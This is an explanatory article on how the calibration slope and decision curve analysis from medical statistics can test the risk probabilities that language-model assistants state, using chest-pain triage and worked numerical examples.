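# Calibration slope and decision curve analysis as tests of the uncertainty that language-model assistants report

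## What is being tested, and with which tools?

The calibration slope and decision curve analysis are methods from medical statistics for judging models that predict a patient's risk. The calibration slope measures whether a model's probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough. Decision curve analysis measures whether acting on those probabilities does more good than harm. Statisticians developed both methods for fixed formulas, but researchers have begun to apply them to assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are general-purpose language models that answer questions in text and will estimate a probability for almost anything when asked.

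Suppose a person at home with chest pain types the symptoms into an assistant, reads that there is "about a 10% chance this is your heart", and must decide whether to go to hospital. That is roughly the figure for an average chest-pain patient in an emergency department. *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain* (Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10% as the share of these patients who turn out to have acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one. *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 10–15%. For tools that rule out heart trouble in emergency medicine, a commonly accepted threshold is a risk of under 1%, according to *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*. Someone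 who hears "90% chance it's nothing" and stays at home may be accepting a risk at least ten times higher than that.

All of this assumes that the 10% is right. Medicine has a routine for checking such numbers.

### Prediction models and how researchers validate them

A clinical prediction model is a fixed formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into a probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event later. The HEART score for chest pain is a simple example. A doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items (the patient's history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors, and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage). The total corresponds to a probability taken from an earlier group of Dutch patients: 1.7% for a score of 0–3, 12% for 4–6, and 65% for 7–10.

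To validate a model, researchers run it on patients whose outcomes they already know and compare the predictions with what happened. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal validation, on patients from the same population that supplied the development data, from external validation, on patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is the harder test, and the more relevant one for a hospital that wants to adopt somebody else's model. Eke Kurt and colleagues externally validated the HEART score on 2,800 patients at one Istanbul hospital. Within 30 days, 402 of them (14.4%) had a heart attack, an unplanned procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, or a cardiac arrest, or died of any cause.

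### Odds, ranking and calibration

If a claim has probability *p* of being true, where *p* is between 0 and 1, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 2 to 98 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
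| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Statisticians like log-odds because equal steps on that scale multiply the odds by equal amounts. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, a step of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them, a step of 0.04. The scale extends infinitely in both directions, so a risk of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, which is a problem because assistants can state such numbers.

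Discrimination is how well a model ranks people. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen person who had the event than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Calibration is whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have the event. If the model gives a person with chest pain a 10% risk of a heart attack, neither a heart attack nor a pulled muscle would show whether that figure was right. Checking it requires many similar statements with known outcomes.

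A model can rank patients perfectly and still give risks that are badly wrong. For example, two of ten patients with chest pain might have a heart problem, and a model might give those two risks of 90% and 80% and the other eight 50% each. Every patient with a heart problem ranks above every patient without one, so the AUC is 1, but the risks add up to 5.7 expected cases when there were only two. Dividing every risk by 100 leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but the patient with a heart problem who was given a risk of 90% is now given 0.9%. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They note that dividing its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against the more thorough operation.

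The opposite failure is just as easy to build. An assistant that told every chest-pain patient in an emergency department "about 10%" would be roughly right on average but have an AUC of 0.5. A person at home can't tell whether the assistant used the details of their case or just gave the average.

The HEART score ranked patients in Istanbul well, but its published probabilities were miscalibrated. Eke Kurt and colleagues found an AUC of 0.83, in line with earlier studies, for the 2,133 people who arrived in the evening, at night, at a weekend or on a holiday. The published probabilities implied 376 events in this group, but 305 occurred. Most of the excess came from the high scorers, for whom the published figure was 65% and the observed rate 50%. How much this matters depends on how a hospital uses the score. Doctors rely only on the ranking if they discharge everyone below 4 points and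 investigate the rest, but if they quote the probability to a patient, the number is too high. An assistant talking to someone at home is much closer to the second situation, because the person has little besides the percentage to go on.

Miscalibration can change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from 2 million British patients. The models discriminated about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment had been offered at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would have selected 206. The paper also reports that published studies check calibration far less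 often than discrimination.

### Stated risk, stated confidence and hedging words

A formula like the HEART score produces one kind of number, but an assistant can express uncertainty in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

"About a 10% chance this is your heart" is a stated risk, meaning a probability that something is true of a person or will happen to them. The patient's later diagnosis shows whether the heart was the cause, as it would for a clinical prediction model's estimate.

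An assistant that says "I'm 90% sure of my answer" is stating its confidence, the probability that its own answer is correct. This is tested by judging the answer, often against an answer key. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine language models questions from the United States medical licensing exam and told them to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer. This test involved no patients. Calibration in this setting means that stated confidence reflects the true likelihood of being correct, the definition given in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*.

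An assistant's confidence in its answer is sometimes equivalent to an estimate of the patient's risk, but usually the two differ. If the question is "is this my heart, yes or no?" and the assistant answers "no, and I'm 90% sure", it is reporting a 10% risk. But an assistant could also be 95% confident that "about 10%" is the correct figure for this patient, and the 95% would then add no information about the patient's heart.

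Assistants also express uncertainty with hedging words such as "probably", "unlikely" and "I can't rule out". These may be the form people meet most often in ordinary conversation, and they have no fixed numerical value unless somebody assigns one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) assigned values in its prompts, which had models rate their answers on a ten-step scale where "Likely" meant 60–70% and "Almost certain" meant 90–100%. The bottom two steps were "No chance", for 0–10%, and "Really unlikely", for 10–20%. These labels do little harm when they describe confidence in quiz answers, as the scale was meant to do. For the person with chest pain, however, the scale would put a 10% risk of a heart problem on the border between "No chance" and "Really unlikely", and few cardiologists would want either label used with a patient.

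### Three ways to get a number from a language model

Researchers can get a probability from a language model by asking for it, reading it from the model's internal calculations, or counting how often repeated answers agree. These methods can produce three different numbers for the same patient.

A user can ask the assistant how confident it is, as the person with chest pain did. This takes almost no effort and works with any assistant, but the number tends to be coarse. The 2024 models that Bentegeac and colleagues examined gave their confidence in multiples of five, nearly always above 80%, whether or not the answer was correct. Assistants still generate the percentage by the same process as the rest of the sentence.

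Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities instead of the text it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can ask a question with two lettered answers, "A" for yes and "B" for no, and read off the probability of "A". Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using two open models, both now old, and 660 hospital patients. They asked about sepsis (which 43% of the patients had), abnormal heart rhythm (16%) and heart failure (11%). The probabilities they read off were all between 0.323 and 0.337.

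That result is extreme, but it shows that the method measures the probability of the next token, which describes how a text is likely to continue given the model's training and the wording of the prompt. This probability need not equal the frequency of sepsis among patients with similar blood results. Developers can tie the two together by training the model further on patients with known outcomes, which directly rewards a high probability on the true answer. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of risk prediction from patients' records, gives this as one reason for preferring token probabilities to stated ones. Another is that token probabilities are finer, with one model producing 1,375 distinct values on a single test set.

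Counting agreement means running the same question many times and taking the share of runs that give a particular answer. If 18 of 20 runs say "not your heart", agreement on that answer is 90%. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that a confident model should give stable answers, though stable answers can still be wrong. Agreement measures how firmly the assistant settles on an answer, so it could serve as a measure of confidence, but it is a poor measure of a patient's risk. If the true risk is 10%, the best yes-or-no answer is "no", and a well-informed assistant should give it in all 20 runs. The risk estimated from agreement would then be zero.

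The methods also differ in how many runs they need and what access they require. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists asking as a single run with no special access, agreement as one run for every repeat, and token probabilities as a single run that requires access to the model's probabilities. Companies do not always grant that access, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 for this reason. Published comparisons disagree about which method gives the best-calibrated numbers, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the method that appears best can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. A person using an assistant at home sees only the stated number.

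### Why the number changes

The HEART score always returns the same total for the same five inputs, but an assistant may give different answers to the same prompt. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes several causes. An assistant usually picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities, so two runs of one prompt can diverge. Its answer also depends on how the prompt is phrased and what came earlier in the conversation. Companies also update their models, so the same product name can cover a different model a few months later. Developers can reduce the randomness in token choice through a setting called temperature, but people using an ordinary chat window generally cannot.

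The variation can extend to how a model weighs each fact. In an early experiment, *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT the same simulated patients in five separate sessions and asked how much weight each fact carried. Recent aspirin use raised the risk in four sessions and lowered it in the fifth, so they had in effect tested five formulas. Other setups look steadier. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports no significant variation when language models calculated a heart-surgery risk score ten times.

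A validation study of the HEART score is useful to the next patient because clinicians will score that patient by the same rule. A validation study of an assistant covers particular runs of a set of prompts on one version. A person who then asks the assistant about chest pain gets a new run, prompted by their own words and perhaps from a newer model. It is an open question whether a calibration slope or decision curve computed from the study's answers still describes the system that produces the new one, and what researchers would have to hold fixed or average over for it to do so.

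## What does the calibration slope measure?

The calibration slope comes from a regression that the British statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. It needs a set of predictions and, for each one, a record of whether the event happened. The equation is

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the prediction

and the fitting procedure finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The slope is *b*. If the predictions are right, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and the equation returns every prediction unchanged.

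Multiplying log-odds by *b* raises the odds to the power *b*. Suppose *a* is 0 and an assistant says 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. With a slope of 0.5, the real odds are the square root of that, 3 to 1, so the real probability is 75%. With a slope of 2, the real odds are 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. The predictions are therefore too extreme when the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough when it is above 1. Cox described the probabilities in these two cases as ones that "vary too much" or "do not vary enough" (quoted in Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). At a slope of 0, the fitted risk is the same whatever the prediction, and at a negative slope, higher predictions tend to go with lower risk.

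### A worked example

An assistant assesses 1,000 patients. It tells half of them that their risk is 10% and the other half that it is 90%.

| Stated risk | Log-odds of stated risk | Patients | Events | Observed rate | Log-odds of observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | 500 | 125 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 500 | 375 | 75% | 1.10 |

With only two stated values the fitted line passes exactly through both points, so the regression can be done by hand:

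*b* = (1.10 + 1.10) / (2.20 + 2.20) = 2.20 / 4.40 = 0.5

*a* = 1.10 − 0.5 × 2.20 = 0

The assistant was right on average, because its statements implied 50 + 450 = 500 events and 500 occurred, but each statement was too extreme.

To recalibrate the assistant, researchers put its later statements through the fitted equation. A stated 10% has log-odds of −2.20, and half of that is −1.10, which corresponds to 25%. In the same way, 90% becomes 75%. The order of the patients does not change, so the AUC stays at 0.75. The equation also converts numbers that the assistant never gave in the test, such as 2% to 12.5% and 99% to 91%, but those conversions depend entirely on the assumption that the relation is a straight line in log-odds.

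### Two different intercepts

Statisticians usually estimate the "calibration intercept" in a validation study by fixing *b* at 1 and fitting *a* alone, rather than fitting *a* and *b* together. The result, calibration-in-the-large, is the single shift in log-odds that makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number. It is positive when the predictions are too low on average and negative when they are too high.

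The jointly fitted *a* is instead the log-odds of the event among people told 50%, since the log-odds of 50% is zero. Where risks are low, perhaps nobody was told anything close to 50%, and *a* can be badly misleading. Suppose an assistant tells 500 people with chest pain that their risk is 2% and another 500 that it is 10%, and that 20 people in the first group (4%) and 40 in the second (8%) turn out to have a heart problem. The stated risks implied 10 + 50 = 60 cases, which matches the number observed, so calibration-in-the-large is 0. The joint fit gives a slope of 0.43 and an intercept of −1.49. Anyone who mistook −1.49 for calibration-in-the-large would conclude that the assistant grossly overestimated risk.

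In this group, the fitted line crosses the line of perfect calibration at about 6.7%. Stated risks below that were too low and stated risks above it were too high, so "too extreme" here means too far from 6.7%, not from 50%.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

The standard way to correct overconfident probabilities in machine learning is temperature scaling. For a yes-or-no outcome, it multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by the same factor, 1/temperature, as in the formula in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026). This is Cox's regression with the intercept held at 0. The slope equals 1/temperature, so the first example above has a temperature of 2. Mattei and Loureiro think Cox's paper was probably the first to use the method.

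The correction works without an intercept in the first example, where the right intercept is 0, but it fails in the chest-pain example. Any temperature above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%, which raises all the risks in a group whose average was already right. The best-fitting temperature there is only about 1.05, and it turns 2% and 10% into 2.4% and 10.9%, when the observed rates were 4% and 8%. Using the slope of 0.43 from the joint fit without its intercept would be far worse, because the assistant would then report 16% and 28%. Using both the slope and the intercept gives 4% and 8%. For rare conditions, then, the identity between slope and temperature holds only if the slope was also fitted without an intercept.

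The temperature setting that controls an assistant's randomness applies the same formula when choosing the next token, so changing it does not correct the percentage that the assistant writes. Correcting that percentage requires data from patients whose outcomes are known.

Recalibration with both *a* and *b* goes by the name of logistic recalibration in medicine and Platt scaling in machine learning. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) compares it with several alternatives:

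- Beta calibration replaces the log-odds with two separate terms, the logarithm of the stated probability and the logarithm of its complement, each with its own weight. The correction can then differ between the low end and the high end.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that may only go up, with no assumption about its shape.
- Binning replaces each prediction with the observed frequency among predictions in the same range.

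In that paper, the task was labelling pixels in images. Binning did best, and temperature scaling did poorly on several datasets. But a single image supplies thousands of data points. With only a few hundred patients, a method that estimates two numbers is much less likely to fit noise than binning is.

Someone who builds a clinical prediction model can also re-estimate the weight of each predictor. A hospital that uses a company's assistant usually can't, so it has to correct the probability the assistant reports.

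### Four levels of calibration

The intercept and slope summarise a whole calibration curve in two numbers, so they can miss much of the miscalibration in it. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

| Level | Condition | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | Calibration-in-the-large, or observed events divided by expected events |
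| Weak | Calibration-in-the-large is 0 and the slope is 1 | Cox's regression |
| Moderate | Among people given a risk of *x*%, *x*% have the event | A flexible calibration curve |
| Strong | The same is true for every combination of patient characteristics | Rarely possible |

Mean calibration is easy to achieve, since a model that gives everyone the average risk has it. Weak calibration is stricter but still lets errors cancel. Suppose an assistant gives four equally large groups risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and the observed rates are 5%, 43%, 57% and 95%. The slope is 1.00 and the intercept is 0, even though the event happened to 43% of the people who were told 30%. The predictions of 10% and 90% were not extreme enough, those of 30% and 70% were too extreme, and these errors cancelled in the regression.

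Researchers therefore also plot a flexible curve of the observed rate against the predicted risk, which doesn't force the relation to be a straight line in log-odds. Methods such as loess and splines estimate the rate at each point from patients with similar predictions. In one simulation in the 2016 paper, the risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, but the model used the raw value. The slope and intercept were perfect on the 10,000 patients used to build the model, but the flexible curve still bent away from the diagonal. If an assistant answers only in multiples of five, researchers can skip the smoothing and compare each stated value with its observed rate, as long as enough patients received each value.

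Strong calibration is what an individual patient would want, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. Their simulated model had four predictors with three possible values each, or 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the results for individual combinations still missed the diagonal, and they came close only with 10 million. An assistant reads free text, so the number of combinations has no practical limit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration, and prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no worse, on average, than treating everyone or treating no one.

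### Why slopes fall below 1

The usual cause of a low slope in a clinical prediction model is overfitting. A model built on too few patients, or with too many adjustable parameters, fits chance patterns in the data along with real ones, which makes some predictors look stronger than they are. Those chance patterns don't recur in new patients, so the model's predictions are too spread out, with risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

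The 2016 simulations reproduce this with a model whose form was correct. When the model was built on 100 patients (56 with the event) and tested on 10,000 others, it was overfitted and its predictions were too extreme. Building it on 10,000 patients removed most of the problem. A model fitted by ordinary logistic regression has a slope of exactly 1 on its own development data, however badly it is overfitted, so the slope can reveal overfitting only when it is measured on new patients or with techniques that imitate them. Statisticians try to prevent overfitting by using simpler models or penalties that shrink each predictor's weight towards zero.

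A low slope can have causes other than overfitting, though. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues described a model that estimates the risk of obstructive coronary artery disease in people with stable chest pain. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 centres, a large sample for a regression model. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too extreme and too high. Differences between the populations, or in how hospitals measured the predictors, seem at least as likely as overfitting to explain this. Random variation in the predictions also lowers the slope, which matters particularly for assistants.

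Overfitting to a small group of patients can't be the direct cause when nobody has fitted the assistant to patients' outcomes. Mattei and Loureiro, citing work by Nakkiran and colleagues, write that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, and step-by-step reasoning before an answer can both worsen their calibration.

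### What a slope of 1 leaves open

Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, object to the name "calibration slope". Cox called the statistic a measure of spread and did not use the word calibration. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction does not change the slope, so a model that reports 50% and 90% when the true rates are 10% and 50% has a slope of exactly 1.

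They give a real example from blood pressure, where the prediction is in millimetres of mercury and the regression is linear. An equation that predicts the difference between readings at the clinic and at home had a slope of 1.015. Adding 30 mm Hg to every prediction made the equation overestimate the difference in every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but the slope was still 1.015.

Stevens and Poppe found that 17 of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported a calibration slope used it as their only measure of calibration. In 12 validations of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, they found that the slope had almost no correlation with the ratio of expected to observed events (0.016) but a very high one with the AUC (0.95). They suggest calling it "the Cox slope" instead. The slope and the AUC are still different measures, because doubling every predicted log-odds halves the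 slope and leaves the AUC unchanged. But their main objection holds, since the slope alone is not enough to assess calibration. Reporting calibration-in-the-large next to it is a simple remedy.

A model can have a calibration slope near 1 and still predict risks that are too low overall. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women and found a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right. However, calibration-in-the-large was 0.81, and 23% more women had a malignant tumour than the model predicted. A shift of 0.81 in log-odds turns a stated 10% into 20%.

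Published papers also misread these numbers. In *A machine learning-based prognostic model for de novo metastatic HR-positive breast cancer*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted death within three years. They reported a slope of 0.97 and a calibration-in-the-large of −2.83, and judged the overall calibration acceptable. Taken at face value, −2.83 means that the actual odds of death were about one-seventeenth of the predicted odds, so about 6% of patients with a predicted risk of 50% would die within three years.

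The model was probably not that far off. The paper's sensitivity, specificity and F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who died) together imply that about 23% of the assessed patients died and that about 37% had a predicted risk above 50%. A prediction would have to start at 83% for a correction of −2.83 to bring it down to 23%. The intercept may have been miscalculated, or it may belong to a different set of predictions. A reader who looked only at the slope would not have noticed the problem.

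Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Malnutrition Severity Drives Mortality in Geriatric Heart Failure*, made a different mistake. Their model for deaths in hospital had a slope of 1.358 in a test on 191 patients, which suggests underconfidence, but they wrote that it suggested overconfidence. They also reported an intercept of 1.064. If that comes from the same fit as the slope, as their description of the curve implies, a predicted 20% corresponded to a real risk of about 31%, and a predicted 50% to about 74%. Someone who corrected for overconfidence would shrink the predictions further and make them worse.

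### Comparison with expected calibration error and the Brier score

Machine-learning papers, including most of those on language models, usually report expected calibration error instead of a slope. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins and average the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across bins, giving more weight to fuller bins. Many papers also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower values are better on both measures.

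The table shows all these measures for two groups of 500 patients with observed rates of 25% and 75%, as in the first example. Only the assistant's statements change.

| Told to the two groups | Slope | Calibration-in-the-large | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| 40% and 60% | 2.71 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| 50% and 90% | 1.00 | −1.10 | 0.20 | 0.230 |
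| 25% and 75% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 50% to everyone | none | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The first two assistants make opposite mistakes and need opposite corrections, but they have the same expected calibration error and Brier score, and only the slope distinguishes them. The third assistant has a perfect slope but the largest calibration error in the table. The last has no calibration error but is useless for distinguishing between patients, a failure that affects its Brier score but not its expected calibration error.

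Expected calibration error also depends on how the predictions are binned. If one bin holds equal numbers of people told 10% and people told 40%, and 25% of each group have the event, the bin's average gap is zero although every stated risk was wrong. The measure also counts percentage points, which makes it insensitive to errors at low risks. Telling people 1% when the truth is 3% adds only two points, although the real risk is three times the stated one. In log-odds, that gap is about as large as the one between 50% and 75%. Errors of this size at low risks are the main concern for an assistant that helps people decide whether chest pain can wait.

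The Brier score has the advantage that, on average, no set of predictions can beat the true probabilities. But it mixes calibration with discrimination, and it depends on how common the event is. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a score of 0.25 when half of them have the event and 0.09 when one in ten does. Lin and colleagues report a score of 0.209, but in a group with the 22.7% death rate of their training data, predicting 22.7% for every patient would get a better score, about 0.175.

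None of these summaries shows where on the scale the errors lie, so Van Calster and colleagues treat the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, as the main tool.

### How many patients a slope needs

A slope from one study is often a rough estimate. In the example with 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 0.5 runs from 0.43 to 0.57. With 40 patients in the same proportions (5 events among the 20 told 10%, and 15 among the 20 told 90%), the slope is still 0.5, but the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.83.

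Real predictions are mostly less spread out than 10% and 90%, so the intervals for the slope are wider. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated model for deep-vein thrombosis. With about 100 events among 461 patients, the interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average, so a typical study would be compatible with slopes from about 0.77 to 1.23. Doubling the number of patients reduced the average width to 0.33. The interval for the AUC was only 0.09 wide in the smaller studies.

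The slope therefore tends to determine how large a study has to be. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* uses the example of a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. Estimating the slope with an interval of width 0.3 requires 949 patients, 408 of them with the event, while estimating the AUC with an interval of width 0.1 requires 347. For flexible calibration curves, the 2016 paper on the four levels suggested at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley and colleagues advise researchers to calculate the sample size for their own model and setting instead of using such rules of thumb.

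The precision of an estimated calibration slope depends on how widely the predictions are spread. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant is tested on 1,000 patients. If it gives half of them a probability of 10% and the other half 90%, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.91 to 1.09. If it gives them 45% and 55% instead, the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.62. Estimating the slope precisely therefore takes a much larger test when an assistant gives nearly everyone similar probabilities.

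A small test can also fail when every prediction in the calibration data falls on the correct side of 50%. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the best-fitting temperature is then zero. The slope is therefore infinite, and recalibration would turn every statement into a certainty.

The heart-failure model with the slope of 1.358 was tested on 191 patients, of whom 40 died. A rough scaling from the thrombosis simulations suggests an interval about 0.7 wide around that slope, with 1 close to its lower end. The slope suggests that the model's predictions were too moderate, but 40 deaths are too few to be sure.

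## How does decision curve analysis tell whether acting on a prediction does good?

A calibration slope can't show whether acting on an assistant's predictions does good, because the harm from a wrong prediction depends on the risk at which a doctor would treat. For example, the assistant that told 500 patients their risk was 10% and another 500 that theirs was 90% was wrong about both groups, whose real risks were 25% and 75%. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 50% or more would treat the same 500 with or without recalibration, so the error would do no harm. But a doctor who treats at 20% or more would leave untreated the 500 patients whose real risk was 25%. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to measure this harm that needs no data beyond the predictions and outcomes of an ordinary validation study.

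### From a threshold to an exchange rate

The method starts from the threshold probability, the lowest probability at which a person would choose to act. Acting can mean having a biopsy, taking a drug or going to hospital with chest pain. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, write *B* for the benefit of acting to someone who has the disease and *C* for its cost to someone who does not. For a person whose probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain from acting is

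*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the threshold *t* the person is indifferent, so the gain is zero and

*C* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The right-hand side is the odds of the threshold. Someone who would go to hospital at a 10% risk of a heart problem, but not at 9%, counts a needless trip as one-ninth as bad as a missed heart problem. Someone with a threshold of 1% counts it as one ninety-ninth as bad.

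Now let *n* people follow a model, each acting if their prediction is at or above *t*. Every true positive (TP) gains *B* and every false positive (FP) loses *C*. Dividing the total by *n* gives a figure per person, and dividing by *B* expresses it in caught cases:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases in every 100 people with no needless actions. The threshold determines both who acts and how heavily the formula counts a needless action. The formula no longer contains *B* and *C*, so researchers don't have to put a number on how bad a heart attack is.

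### The two default lines

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, next to two policies that ignore the model. Acting on no one has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Acting on everyone has a net benefit of

event rate − (1 − event rate) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The line for acting on every case starts at the event rate when the threshold *t* is 0. It falls as *t* rises, because needless actions are weighted more heavily, and reaches zero when *t* equals the event rate. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit there is above both this line and zero, the net benefit of never acting.

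Vickers and Elkin tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate. The curves showed at which thresholds a model had any value, how large the benefit was, and which of several models was best.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives a simpler prostate example with invented numbers. A hundred men have raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, and 25 of them have a high-grade tumour. Doctors could biopsy all 100 men or only the 72 who test positive on a new marker, who include 22 of the 25 with a high-grade tumour. The table gives the net benefit of each policy.

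| Threshold | Weight of a needless biopsy | Biopsy all 100 men | Biopsy the 72 positive on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

Compared with a biopsy for everyone, the marker avoids 25 needless biopsies and misses 3 tumours, which is about 8 biopsies avoided per tumour missed. A doctor with a threshold of 10% wants at least 9 avoided per tumour missed, so the marker falls just short. Using the marker becomes the better policy at thresholds above about 11%. A doctor could not have worked this out from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

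Most of a decision curve covers thresholds that nobody would use, so researchers first have to fix a reasonable range. For the biopsy, Vickers and colleagues use 5% to 20%. They suggest that a urologist might defend the lower limit because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that, and the upper limit because few men with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. If one model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, nobody has to agree on the exact threshold.

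When the usual practice is to act on everyone, the number of actions avoided may be easier to understand. Researchers calculate it by dividing the model's advantage over acting on everyone by the odds of the threshold. An advantage of 0.01 at a threshold of 10% is equivalent to 9 fewer needless biopsies per 100 men, with no extra cancers missed.

### Net benefit in the 10%/90% example

At a threshold of 20%, patients act if their stated risk is at least 20%. Here, the 500 people told 90% act. Of these, 375 have the event and 125 do not. Each needless action offsets a quarter of the benefit of catching one case, so the net benefit is 0.375 − 0.125 × 1/4 = 0.344. If everyone acted, the net benefit would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.375, so at this threshold patients would do better to ignore the assistant and all act.

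The next table shows the same calculation at other thresholds and adds two assistants assessed on the same patients. One gives the recalibrated risks of 25% and 75%. The other is underconfident and gives 40% and 60%.

| Threshold | Told 10% and 90% | Told 25% and 75% | Told 40% and 60% | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
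| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.667 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.125 | 0 | 0 | −1.500 | 0 |

The overconfident assistant does harm at thresholds from just above 10% up to 25%, and from 75% up to 90%. At a threshold of 80%, for example, 500 people act because they were told their risk was 90%, but only 75% of them have the event. People with that threshold would not act on a 75% risk, so the result is worse than if nobody had acted. Between 25% and 75%, the assistant is as good as a perfectly calibrated one.

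Recalibration removes the harm at both the low and high thresholds. The assistant now reports a risk of either 25% or 75%, so everyone with a threshold of 20% acts and no one with a threshold of 80% does. At these thresholds the recalibrated assistant is no better than a default policy of always acting or never acting, because neither reported risk would change a person's decision.

The timid assistant never does worse than the better default. But it loses useful information at thresholds from 25% to 40% and from 60% to 75%, where people follow a default even though the assistant could have separated those who should act from those who should not.

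### What miscalibration does in general

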